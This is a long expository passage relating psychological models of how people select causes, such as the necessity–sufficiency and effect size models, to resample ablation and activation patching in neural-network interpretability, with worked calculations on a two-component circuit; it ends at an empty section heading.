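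The ratings of 357 participants followed this pattern. The top flipper's rating averaged 7.11 when the flipper the ball never reached came to rest pointing away from its bucket, and 4.95 when it came to rest pointing at the bucket. The rating also depended slightly on where that flipper usually pointed, averaging 6.10 when it usually pointed away from the bucket and 5.91 when it usually pointed at it. This difference was statistically significant, and it is hard to explain unless people consider where the ball might have gone instead.

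Quillien and Lucas also predicted that abnormal inflation would occur only when the unreached flipper pointed away, because the win then depended on the top flipper. In that condition, participants rated the top flipper 7.24 when it rarely sent the ball that way and 6.98 when it usually did. In the other condition, the ratings were 4.96 and 4.94. The contrast between the two conditions was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so this part of the evidence is weaker.

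The effect size model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the eight average ratings, compared with 0.81 for the necessity–sufficiency model and only 0.08 for the effect size model without copying. The necessity–sufficiency model did not predict the effect of the unreached flipper's habit. It also predicted abnormal deflation when that flipper pointed at its bucket, but the ratings showed no such deflation.

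### Hidden causes and longer chains

People often have to work out what happened before they can explain it. Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) studied this in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, giving 284 participants stories such as one about a television cookery contest. Participants could see whether the contestant had finished a main dish and a dessert, but not whether either dish had impressed the judges. They knew how likely each of these four events was, and chose one to explain why the contestant passed or failed.

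When both visible events had happened and the contestant passed, participants who chose a visible event tended to pick the rarer one, as the effect size model predicts for these structures. But across all the cases, participants chose a hidden event 61% of the time. This was more often than the model predicted, even though the model included a step for inferring what had probably happened. Droop and colleagues suggest that people like to pass on something they had to work out, because it saves the listener the effort. If so, causal selection depends partly on what is useful to say, which neither sampling model represents.

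Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, combined hidden factors with a chain of causes. They taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C each usually cause D. B and D also occasionally occur for other reasons. Each student made 56 judgments. Some were general, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. Others concerned one of five particular mice, such as how likely it would have been to have A if it had lacked B, or to what extent it had D because it had A.

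Rehder and colleagues compared four models of how people imagine alternatives. The baseline model uses only what is true of mice in general, not what is known about the particular mouse. The stability parameter s comes from the second model, Lucas and Kemp's extended structural model. For hidden factors, such as whatever conditions allow A to cause B, this model takes a weighted average of their probability in mice in general and their probability in this mouse. If those conditions hold in 60% of mice but there is a 90% chance that they held in this one, the model uses 75% when s = 0.5.

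The other two models generate a chain of imagined possibilities, starting from the actual mouse and altering each one to make the next. The counterfactual mutation sampler alters the hormones, and the exogenous sampler alters the hidden background factors. Longer chains move further from the actual mouse and towards mice in general, so the length of the chain plays the same role as s. In a simplified version with four independent factors, suppose that each step redraws one factor chosen at random. The chance that a given factor has not been redrawn is 42% (0.75³) after three steps and 0.3% after 20.

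| Model | Average correlation with a student's judgments | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Extended structural model | 0.68 | 40% |
| Exogenous sampler | 0.68 | 29% |
| Counterfactual mutation sampler | 0.61 | 10% |
| Baseline | 0.57 | 21% |

All four models scored causes by correlation, as the effect size model does, so the experiment did not test the necessity–sufficiency model. It did show that most students took the particular mouse into account.

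The two best models fit the students' averages much better than they fit individual students. Their predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average ratings of causes. When Rehder and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student and then averaged those correlations, the result was 0.73. For the "what if" questions, the correlation fell from about 0.95 to 0.64. Individual quirks and random error cancel out in an average, so a model can match a group closely without describing how any one member thinks. The same caution applies to the high correlations in the urn and flipper studies, which also used average ratings.

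Students differed widely in how much weight they gave to the actual mouse. The best-fitting value of s was above 0.75 for a few students and close to zero for some. The median was 0.26, far below the 0.73 that best fitted the urn and flipper studies. About a fifth of students barely distinguished between a question about a particular mouse and the same question about mice in general.

Some errors were systematic. For example, one mouse had A, C and D but not B. Students gave lower estimates than the models of how likely it would have been to have D if it had lacked C. Rehder and colleagues suggest that the students assumed B would still have been absent, whereas the models allowed a substantial chance that it would be present. People may therefore be more likely to keep some facts unchanged than others when they imagine alternatives. Quillien and Lucas allow for this possibility, but they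 used a single value of s for every variable to keep their model from becoming too flexible.

### When one cause gets there first

The models fail more plainly in cases of preemption, where one cause brings about the outcome before another can. In Woodward's bottle example, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, so people credit only her throw, however often each of them throws. If we describe the case with a disjunctive equation, in which either throw is enough to break the bottle, the necessity–sufficiency model scores each throw by its sampling propensity. If Billy usually throws (0.9) and Suzy seldom does (0.1), Billy scores 0.9 and Suzy 0.1, although people credit Suzy. The effect size model also gives Billy the higher score.

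Quillien and Lucas assume that people work out which factors contributed to the outcome before scoring them. That step would exclude Billy's throw, but a different theory has to supply it. Droop and colleagues use a simple rule for this step, which mainly excludes events that did not occur when the outcome did. Billy did throw and the bottle did break, so the rule would not exclude his throw. Droop and colleagues note that more sophisticated accounts exist.

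It isn't always clear which cases belong to this earlier step. In one experiment, a bet pays out if either of two basketball players scores a three-point shot. One scores early and the other late, and people say that the early basket won the bet. Quillien and Lucas count such results in favour of counterfactual models, which predict a preference for early events in disjunctive structures because people more readily imagine alternatives to recent events. Woodward replies that people aren't selecting between two causes here, because the early basket had already won the bet and the later one made no difference. On that reading, the result doesn't support a theory of selection.

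Woodward also describes a problem for the sampling models that doesn't involve preemption. In animations made by Gerstenberg and Icard, a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past their blockers and hit it. When both are blocked, either blockage alone would have kept the ball out, so the structure is disjunctive. Both models predict that people will favour the blockage that usually happens, but participants chose each blockage half the time. In another experiment, adults did show the predicted preference when a music box that needed two spinning stars stayed silent. The models therefore do not always fail when an outcome is absent, though it is unclear why the two experiments differ.

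### Do people really draw samples?

Neither Icard and colleagues nor Quillien and Lucas insist that people literally draw samples. Quillien and Lucas point out that we might correctly predict someone's answer to a probability question by assuming they drew samples, even if they used an equation. Quillien and Lucas also leave open how people decide what to vary. For example, someone whose houseplants die does not imagine the Pope watering them, though that would have saved the plants.

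Woodward thinks a simpler account, without repeated sampling or a stability parameter, can explain the urn results. It takes the most probable combination of draws that was enough to win, and predicts that people will rate the less probable draw in that combination highest. In Study 2a, the player needed two coloured balls and drew three. The most probable winning pair came from the common and middling urns, and participants did rate the middling draw, the less probable of the two, highest. When the common urn yielded a black ball in Study 2b, only the rare and middling draws remained, and the account correctly predicts the highest rating for the rare one.

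However, the rule gives the wrong answer in Study 3, where the player drew three coloured balls and needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball to win. The most probable winning pair was orange (95%) and the common purple (90%), so the rule picks the purple ball, but participants rated the orange one highest. Woodward's rule therefore can't replace the sampling models as it stands. Its success in Study 2 still shows that a short calculation can produce a pattern of ratings that looks like the product of sampling.

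*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence that normality affects what people think of. Participants gave the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person might watch in a day. Other participants estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number lay between the average and the ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

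In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called flubbing. They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when more flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was unhealthy. Participants' estimates of the average amount they had seen differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes. Multiplying an amount's frequency by its goodness predicted the answers better than adding the two.

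Multiplying probability by goodness would help explain the pen story, where professors usually take pens although they should not. Suppose a professor takes a pen 80% of the time, and taking one has a goodness of 0.1 while leaving it has a goodness of 1. The products are 0.08 for taking the pen and 0.2 for leaving it, so 71% of the time people would imagine the professor leaving it, although this happens only 20% of the time. The goodness values are invented, but they show how the rule against taking pens could outweigh the habit of taking them.

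These experiments support the claim that sampling propensity depends on both kinds of norm, but they are weaker evidence that people make causal judgments by sampling. Bear and colleagues collected one number per person for each quantity, so the answers show how thoughts vary between people. One person's successive thoughts might follow a different pattern. Participants also did not imagine alternatives to a past event or judge its cause.

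A model of the process could make predictions that a formula for the final score cannot. If a cause's score in the necessity–sufficiency model is 0.75, the formula gives 0.75 every time. Someone who imagined only four rounds would get 0.5 or less about a quarter of the time, while someone who imagined 100 would nearly always get between 0.65 and 0.85. So one person's repeated answers to the same question should vary, most of all for causes with middling scores, and vary less when the person has longer to think. Random error in using a rating scale would also make answers vary, but there is no obvious reason for it to be greatest at middling scores.

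Rehder and colleagues say their exogenous sampler can predict response times, the effects of time pressure and how much a person's answers vary. They fitted it only to the judgments themselves, where it did almost exactly as well as the extended structural model, so those data cannot show whether people go through the sampler's steps. Testing people under time pressure might show this. If hurried people make shorter chains, the possibilities they imagine should stay closer to what happened. In the flipper game, their ratings should then depend more on where the unreached flipper stopped and less on where it usually points.

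## Resample ablation in neural networks: the procedure and its results

Nobody can watch a person imagine alternatives, but a researcher who ablates part of a neural network chooses each replacement and can record everything that follows. To resample-ablate one component, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the network on an input, store its activations and note the output.
2. Draw another input at random from a dataset, run the network on that, and store the component's activation.
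3. Run the first input again, with the component's activation from the second input in place of its own.
4. Let the network recompute everything downstream of the component.
5. Measure how much the output has changed.
6. Repeat with many other inputs and draws, and average the changes.

Many studies use a task called indirect object identification. Researchers give GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which it should continue with "Mary". The model assigns every possible next word a score, called a logit, and researchers often measure performance by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". They then resample a component, usually an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. If the difference is normally 3 and averages 1 under resampling, the ablation effect is 2.

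### Removing one component or keeping a circuit

The steps above test one component while the rest of the network runs normally. In another design, researchers propose a circuit, keep its activations and resample everything outside it. If the circuit is sufficient for the task, the network should still perform it well. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) tests a circuit for choosing verb forms by resampling every attention head outside it. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies the same design to a protein model, but replaces the outside activations with zeros.

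Resampling one component shows whether the network needs it when everything else is intact. Resampling everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit is enough when the rest of the network carries information about other inputs. The second test is usually harsher because it replaces many activations at once.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extended the second design to test detailed explanations of what each component computes. If a component represents only some fact about the input, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which that fact holds. If a component is irrelevant, its activation on any input should work as a replacement. Causal scrubbing works back from the output, makes all the replacements that the explanation permits, and measures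 how well the network performs.

The researchers tried this on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every opening parenthesis has a later closing partner, and no closing ones are left over. The researchers thought that two attention heads checked whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and began with an opening one, and that a third head checked whether every opening parenthesis had a later partner. A string is balanced only if it passes both checks, so the explanation is conjunctive.

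The string `())(`, for example, passes the first check and fails the second. Causal scrubbing might replace the first two heads' outputs with their outputs on `(())`, which also passes the first check. It might replace the third head's output with its output on `))((`, which also fails the second. The other components' outputs could come from any string. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "unbalanced".

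The researchers then added claims about how the heads obtained their information. They scored each version by the resulting loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. A score of 100% matches the intact network's loss, and 0% matches the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The explanation scored 88% with the added detail about the first two heads, 84% with the detail about the third, and 72% with both. More detailed explanations permit more replacements, any of which could expose an error in the explanation.

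The scrubbed network performed worse than its score of 72% suggests. Its loss was 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the strings and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have had a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse than this partly because it still assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

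A second test concerned induction, in which a language model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared before, the model predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". The researchers' first explanation recovered only 35% of performance, which showed that the standard account of induction left a lot out. They revised it to let an attention head compare three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, and to let information take several more routes. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

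When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that later steps ignore the output altogether. Redwood Research preferred resampling to zeros or means because it tests this claim directly. A random replacement keeps the activation's usual range of values but breaks its connection to the present input. Replacing the activation with zero or its mean instead tests a slightly different network, perhaps in a state that never normally occurs, and removes variation that later steps may rely on.

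Suppose a network normally uses one component but has learned to switch to a spare whenever the first is inactive. Setting the first component to zero activates the spare, so the first looks irrelevant. Resampling its activation instead leaves it active, so later steps may go on using its output and produce the wrong answer, which would show that they relied on the first component.

According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, causal scrubbing made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. But causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset. An incomplete explanation can also score too well, for instance if it leaves out a component that normally makes performance worse.

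The full method had less influence. In comments on *Causal Scrubbing* a few months later, one of the researchers regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the meaning of the lower scores was unclear. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, described the negative results as the core contribution and said they helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris still thought the score was the most reasonable measure available, but suspected that few people used it because it was awkward to implement and made their explanations look bad. The method did have some success on very small models, including one that performs modular arithmetic, where an existing explanation held up well.

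A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a later critique, suggests using the procedure more modestly, as a way to compute what a hypothesis predicts. That seems sensible, since if the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong somewhere, even if nobody knows how to interpret the exact score.

### How the replacement changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of altering a sentence for experiments like the Eiffel Tower one, in which researchers restore one activation from the original sentence and measure how far the model moves back toward the right answer. One method adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words, and the other swaps in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

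Adding noise and swapping words gave different results for where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, processes facts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly in certain layers. The peak was two to five times as high as with word swaps, which showed no such obvious concentration. The two methods also picked out different sets of attention heads on indirect object identification.

Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. The heads that copy the answer normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. With a word swap, they kept their usual pattern but with the names reversed. The results also depended on which words were changed. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of these three heads, whereas altering the first "John" and "Mary"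 revealed all three with almost every technique.

Scores for whole circuits are just as sensitive to the ablation method. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task that recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways and found that resampling gave systematically lower scores than means. When they replaced signals on individual connections instead of whole components' outputs, the scores rose substantially, and one version had a median well over 100%. The circuit also did much better on some sentences than on others, so an average can hide failures.

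Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny hand-built network whose workings they knew exactly. At each position in a string, the network gives the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection appears not to matter, but zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Neither result is a mistake, because the connection's importance depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, much as people's judgments about an ever-present factor like oxygen depend on whether they can take it for granted.

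This difference distorted an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers judged them against a circuit that was correct under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that was correct under resampling and had all three methods test individual connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

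### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to separate the effect of removing information from the effect of inserting false information. They replace a component's activation with the single constant that minimizes the ablated network's average loss. In practice, they start from the mean activation and adjust the constant until the loss stops falling.

Suppose a network's output is one component's activation, which is 2 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half. Let the loss be the squared difference from the normal output. Replacing the activation with zero gives a loss of 4 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 52. Resampling gives an average of 32, because half the draws match the original value and the others differ from it by 8. Replacing the activation with 6 always changes it by 4, so the loss is 16, the lowest average any constant can give.

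A random replacement that is independent of the present input cannot have a lower average loss than the best constant. Its average loss is an average of the losses for each value it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. In the example, resampling and the constant both remove all information about the input. Li and Janson would therefore attribute the extra 16 points of loss under resampling to false information.

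The ablation methods were compared on GPT-2's components, using the indirect object identification task. Each method's ranking of the components was also compared with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a similar sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
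|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, more than four-fifths of the damage from resampling was avoidable without giving the network more information about its input. The choice of ablation method also affects how good the circuit that researchers found by hand looks. An automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss under the other methods, but the best circuit of the same size under optimal ablation had only 29% less loss, so the researchers' circuit looks close to the best available.

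The best constant in optimal ablation may be a value that the component never produces, so Redwood Research's objection to zeros and means, that they test a slightly different network, also applies to optimal ablation. Optimal ablation estimates how well the network could do without a component's information, while resampling shows what happens when the existing network receives ordinary but misplaced information, including the extra damage that the misplaced information causes.

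Some of the damage from an ablation may come from the size of the change rather than the loss of what the component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares two changes to each block's output in a family of image-recognition networks. One replaces the output with its mean, and the other makes a change of the same size in the same place but with its contents shuffled. In the smallest network, the two did almost equal damage. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy, averaged over blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In another network, DeiT-Small, ablating a block reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect content when it matters. Resampling also moves activations, so a drop in performance after resampling could partly reflect the size of the change too.

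### Random draws and fixed pairs

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses fixed pairs of inputs instead of random draws. It specifies counterfactual inputs for each original input, so everyone who uses the benchmark takes replacement activations from the same inputs. For example, a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box might be paired with a version that has the answers in a different order or different letters beside them.

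A random draw from a set of such questions can change the object, the colour, the order and the letter all at once, while a pair can be chosen to differ only in the order. A component that represents the colour might have nearly the same activation on both inputs in that pair, so the replacement would have little effect, even though a random draw would show that the component matters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this selectivity with two kinds of pair, one that changes the correct answer's symbol and one that changes its content.

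Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs because the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the alternative to a sentence about John and Mary contains a random third name, the test measures whether the model ranks Mary above that name, which is easier than choosing between John and Mary. Fixed pairs make results comparable, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Li and Janson add that good pairs may be hard to construct for more general behaviour, and that a paired input can provide useful information because it resembles the original.

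The benchmark's results also depend on the replacement used. On GPT-2, one method for finding circuits had an error of 0.03 with paired inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits had an error of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected pairs to do best because they also used pairs to evaluate the finished circuits. On Qwen-2.5, the three errors were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16, so these results do not show that pairs are better in general. Random draws are more relevant to a comparison with human sampling, because common inputs then supply more of the alternatives.

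### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that a later layer can partly make up for an ablated one, an effect called self-repair. They observed it when they replaced a layer's activations with ones from other prompts, so resampling does not always avoid the problem of the spare component. Self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have explained the effect.

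*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing the change in a head's direct contribution to the correct next word's logit with the change in the logit itself. If resampling a head lowers its direct contribution by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 1.5. The study resampled heads in the language model Pythia-1B across a million tokens (words or word fragments) and found that the rest of the network compensated for many heads in later layers, though usually only in part.

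In the simplest disjunctive structure, either of two heads can supply the right name, so the model fails only when a researcher removes both. In a conjunctive structure, which needs both heads, removing the second does no further damage. Redundancy is therefore likely when a joint ablation does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations. In the MambaVision networks, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Shuffled changes of the same size produced much less of this effect, so the blocks seem to share useful content.

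The disjunctive equation only approximates self-repair in real networks. Repair is incomplete, so removing one head usually has some effect. A backup head may also do little until the first head is removed, like Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not hit it first. Researchers cannot tell from a single ablation whether a second head is this kind of backup or was already supplying the answer.

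Redundancy also complicates circuit searches. ACDC, an automatic method from 2023, ablates connections one at a time and discards any whose removal barely raises the loss. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit works but omits a connection that may have been just as important in the intact network.

The reverse experiment, restoring original activations one at a time as Zhang and Nanda did, can reveal both connections in a disjunctive structure, because either activation alone brings back the right answer. It misses the causes that ordinary ablation finds in a conjunctive structure, where both activations are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result for circuits built from such structures. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank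 Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that restoring any one of several components can reverse a decision even when removing any one of them cannot.

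## A two-input circuit: human sampling models and resample ablation compared

Ablation and restoration give opposite results in conjunctive and disjunctive circuits, and people's causal judgments also reverse between these two structures. We can check how far the resemblance goes by working through a two-component circuit by hand. The calculations below are original and apply the published definitions of the human models and of resample ablation to the same circuit.

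Let C and A be two components of a network, each either active (1) or inactive (0). C is active on 10% of the inputs in a dataset, and A is active on 90%, independently of C. The output E is on (1) or off (0). In the conjunctive circuit E = min(C, A), and in the disjunctive circuit E = max(C, A). On the current input both components are active, so the output is on in both circuits.

### Resampling one component

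To resample C, a researcher draws another input at random and gives C the value it has on that input, while A stays active. C becomes inactive in 90% of draws. In the conjunctive circuit, this turns the output off, so the output's expected value drops by 0.9. Resampling A makes A inactive in only 10% of draws, so the drop is 0.1. In the disjunctive circuit, the component that isn't resampled keeps the output on, so both drops are 0.

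The rare component therefore has nine times the effect of the common one in the conjunctive circuit, although the equation is symmetric in the two. This effect, called abnormal inflation, occurs because a random replacement nearly always differs from a rare activation but usually matches a common one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains ablation with the same two structures. The guide uses "noising" for inserting an activation from a different input into a normal run, and lists resample ablation as another name for it. Noising tests whether an activation was necessary. The guide's example uses a single altered prompt that switches both components off, so both drops in the conjunctive circuit would be 1. Inflation appears only when the replacements are drawn at random, because the drops then depend on how often each component is active.

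The drop corresponds exactly to one part of the necessity–sufficiency model. That model scores C as

P(C = 0) × necessity + P(C = 1) × sufficiency.

Icard and colleagues set necessity to 1 in the conjunctive structure and 0 in the disjunctive one. The drop from resampling C is the probability that the replacement is inactive, multiplied by 1 if losing C turns the output off and by 0 if it doesn't. This equals the first term, P(C = 0) × necessity, if people's sampling propensities match the frequencies in the dataset.

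Without the second term, two of the human effects disappear. The drop from resampling C doesn't depend on how often A is active, so there is no supersession, which would require C's score to fall when A becomes rare. There is also no abnormal deflation, because the drop in the disjunctive circuit is 0 however rare C is.

Quillien and Lucas consider a very similar measure of causal strength, which is how much E changes when one changes C and holds everything else constant. They find it intuitive but reject it as an account of human judgment, because it ignores whether C would still have led to E if the circumstances had been a little different.

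### Adding the sufficiency test

To calculate the missing term, a researcher can keep C's activation, resample A, and measure how often the output stays on. It stays on 90% of the time in the conjunctive circuit and always in the disjunctive one. Multiplying this frequency by P(C = 1) and adding the result to the drop gives the necessity–sufficiency model's scores.

No new experiment is needed here, because keeping C and resampling A is the same run as ablating A. If D(C) and D(A) are the drops from resampling each component, then

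strength of C = D(C) + P(C = 1) × (1 − D(A)).

For the conjunctive circuit, this is 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.99. The formula holds for any circuit with two independent on-or-off components when both are active and the output is on. So a researcher who has ablated each component separately and knows how often each is active can calculate the human model's score. In a larger circuit, the sufficiency test requires resampling everything except C at once, so ablating one component at a time is not enough.

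Interpretability researchers test sufficiency by restoring an original activation in a run on an altered input, a method Heimersheim and Nanda call "denoising". *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, also labels noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

Restoring C in a run on a random input is the same operation as keeping C and resampling A. The result still depends on whether the researcher measures how often the output is on after the restoration, as in the necessity–sufficiency model, or how much the restoration improved the output.

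| Component restored | Output on before | Output on after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, conjunctive | 9% | 90% | 0.81 |
| A, conjunctive | 9% | 10% | 0.01 |
| C, disjunctive | 91% | 100% | 0.09 |
| A, disjunctive | 91% | 100% | 0.09 |

In the disjunctive circuit, C and A now have the same score. The gain equals one of the older measures of causal strength that Icard and colleagues reviewed. That measure wrongly predicts inflation in disjunctive structures.

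The table also shows an exception to the usual rule that denoising one component of a conjunctive circuit has no effect. That rule assumes both components are inactive on the altered input. On a random input, A is usually active, so restoring C alone usually turns the output on.

Some researchers already combine the two tests to work out a circuit's structure. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* runs one search with noising and another with denoising. It classes connections found only by noising as conjunctive, those found only by denoising as disjunctive, and those found by both as additive, meaning their contributions add up. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends a similar combination. The necessity–sufficiency model instead takes the structure as known and averages the tests into one score, with weights that depend on how normal the factor is.

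### Averaging over all inputs

So far, we have considered a single input on which both components are active. Researchers often average an ablation's effect over a whole dataset instead. In this circuit, a plain average would be zero, because resampling turns the output on as often as it turns it off. One solution is to square each change before averaging. Li and Janson score an ablation by the loss between the ablated and intact networks' outputs, which is the mean squared change if the loss is squared error.

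In the conjunctive circuit, C can affect the output only when A is active, which happens on about 900 of every 1,000 inputs. C's original and replacement values differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so resampling C changes about 162 outputs. A's values also differ 18% of the time, but A can affect the output only on the roughly 100 inputs where C is active, so resampling A changes about 18. In the disjunctive circuit, each component can affect the output only when the other is inactive, so resampling C changes about 18 outputs and resampling A about 162.

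This ranking reverses between the two circuits, as people's judgments do. The rare component ranks higher in the conjunctive circuit, and the common one ranks higher in the disjunctive circuit. The single-input test did not show the reversal because A was active on that input, so C could not affect the disjunctive output. The full dataset includes inputs on which A is inactive and C determines the output.

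The counts alone do not show what happens when a component becomes rarer. If C were active on 90% of inputs instead of 10%, its original and replacement values would still differ 18% of the time, and the conjunctive count would still be 162. But the output would be on much more often and vary more. Dividing the mean squared change by twice the variance of the output accounts for this. Twice the variance is the mean squared change from redrawing the entire input, so the resulting score compares the effect of redrawing C alone with that of redrawing everything.

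Let C be active with probability p and A with probability q. In the conjunctive circuit, the output changes when C's two values differ and A is active, which has probability 2p(1 − p)q. The output is on with probability pq, so its variance is pq(1 − pq). The score is

2p(1 − p)q / 2pq(1 − pq) = (1 − p)/(1 − pq).

In the disjunctive circuit, A must be inactive for C to matter, so the output changes with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − q). The output is off with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and its variance is that probability multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The score is

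p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The resampling score uses squared changes, so it is naturally compared with the square of the effect size model's correlation. That square is q(1 − p)/(1 − pq) in the conjunctive circuit and p(1 − q)/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) in the disjunctive one. The table gives C's scores.

| P(C) | P(A) | Resampling, conjunctive | Squared correlation, conjunctive | Resampling, disjunctive | Squared correlation, disjunctive |
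|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Making C rare raises its resampling score in the conjunctive circuit (from 0.53 to 0.99 when A is common) and lowers it in the disjunctive circuit (from 0.91 to 0.11). Making A rare has the opposite effects on C's score. The squared correlation changes in the same directions.

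The squared correlation equals the resampling score multiplied by q in the conjunctive circuit and by 1 − q in the disjunctive one. The squared correlation measures how much of the output's variation one could predict from C alone, and the resampling score measures how much one could not predict from A alone. When both components of a conjunctive circuit are rarely active, C alone predicts very little because A is usually inactive. A alone also leaves most of the variation unpredictable, because the output requires C too. The last row therefore has a resampling score of 0.91 and a squared correlation of 0.09.

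Statisticians call the resampling score a total-effect index. For an on-or-off variable like C, they call the squared correlation a first-order index. Li and Janson regard this older research on variable importance as closely related to ablation, and cite Sobol (1993) and Homma and Saltelli (1996) as part of it.

Gill and colleagues found that inflation is stronger when the other factor is also abnormal. The resampling score may fit this interaction better than the correlation does. In the table, making C rare adds 0.80 to its conjunctive resampling score when A is rare and 0.46 when A is common. It adds 0.08 to the squared correlation when A is rare and 0.42 when A is common. This is only suggestive, because nobody knows the sampling propensities in the stories those participants read.

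Dividing by two also happens to remove the effect of false information that Li and Janson object to in resampling. Replacing C with its mean of 0.1 instead of a random value exactly halves the mean squared change in both circuits. No other constant gives a smaller change, so in this example mean ablation and optimal ablation are the same, and both give the halved resampling score directly.

### Which effects each measure produces

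The next table lists how C's score changes when C or A becomes rarer. Its four columns of changes correspond to abnormal inflation, supersession, abnormal deflation and reverse supersession.

| Measure | C rarer, conjunctive | A rarer, conjunctive | C rarer, disjunctive | A rarer, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Rises | Falls | Falls | No change or a slight rise |
| Necessity–sufficiency model | Rises | Falls | Falls | No change |
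| Effect size model | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Resampling C on the current input | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| Resampling C and A separately, with the two drops combined | Rises | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Gain from restoring C on random inputs | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Resampling C on all inputs, relative to the output's variance | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |

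Whether resample ablation behaves like human judgment therefore depends on what the researcher calculates from it. The simplest version produces only inflation. Two other versions, which are more elaborate, produce the main effects found in people. They differ only in the last column, where the evidence about people is weakest.

Many real circuits may be neither conjunctive nor disjunctive. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that when several components of a network promote the same result, their contributions often add up, so each has its own measurable effect. Researchers had found backup components in language models, but Mueller knew of no large model shown to contain several components that were all active and each sufficient for the same result.

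If E = C + A, resampling on the current input again gives drops of 0.9 for C and 0.1 for A. But over the whole dataset, C and A each account for half of the output's variance, so each scores 0.5. So in an additive circuit, ablation on a single input can score the rare component higher even though neither component matters more overall.

### How much of the actual case stays fixed

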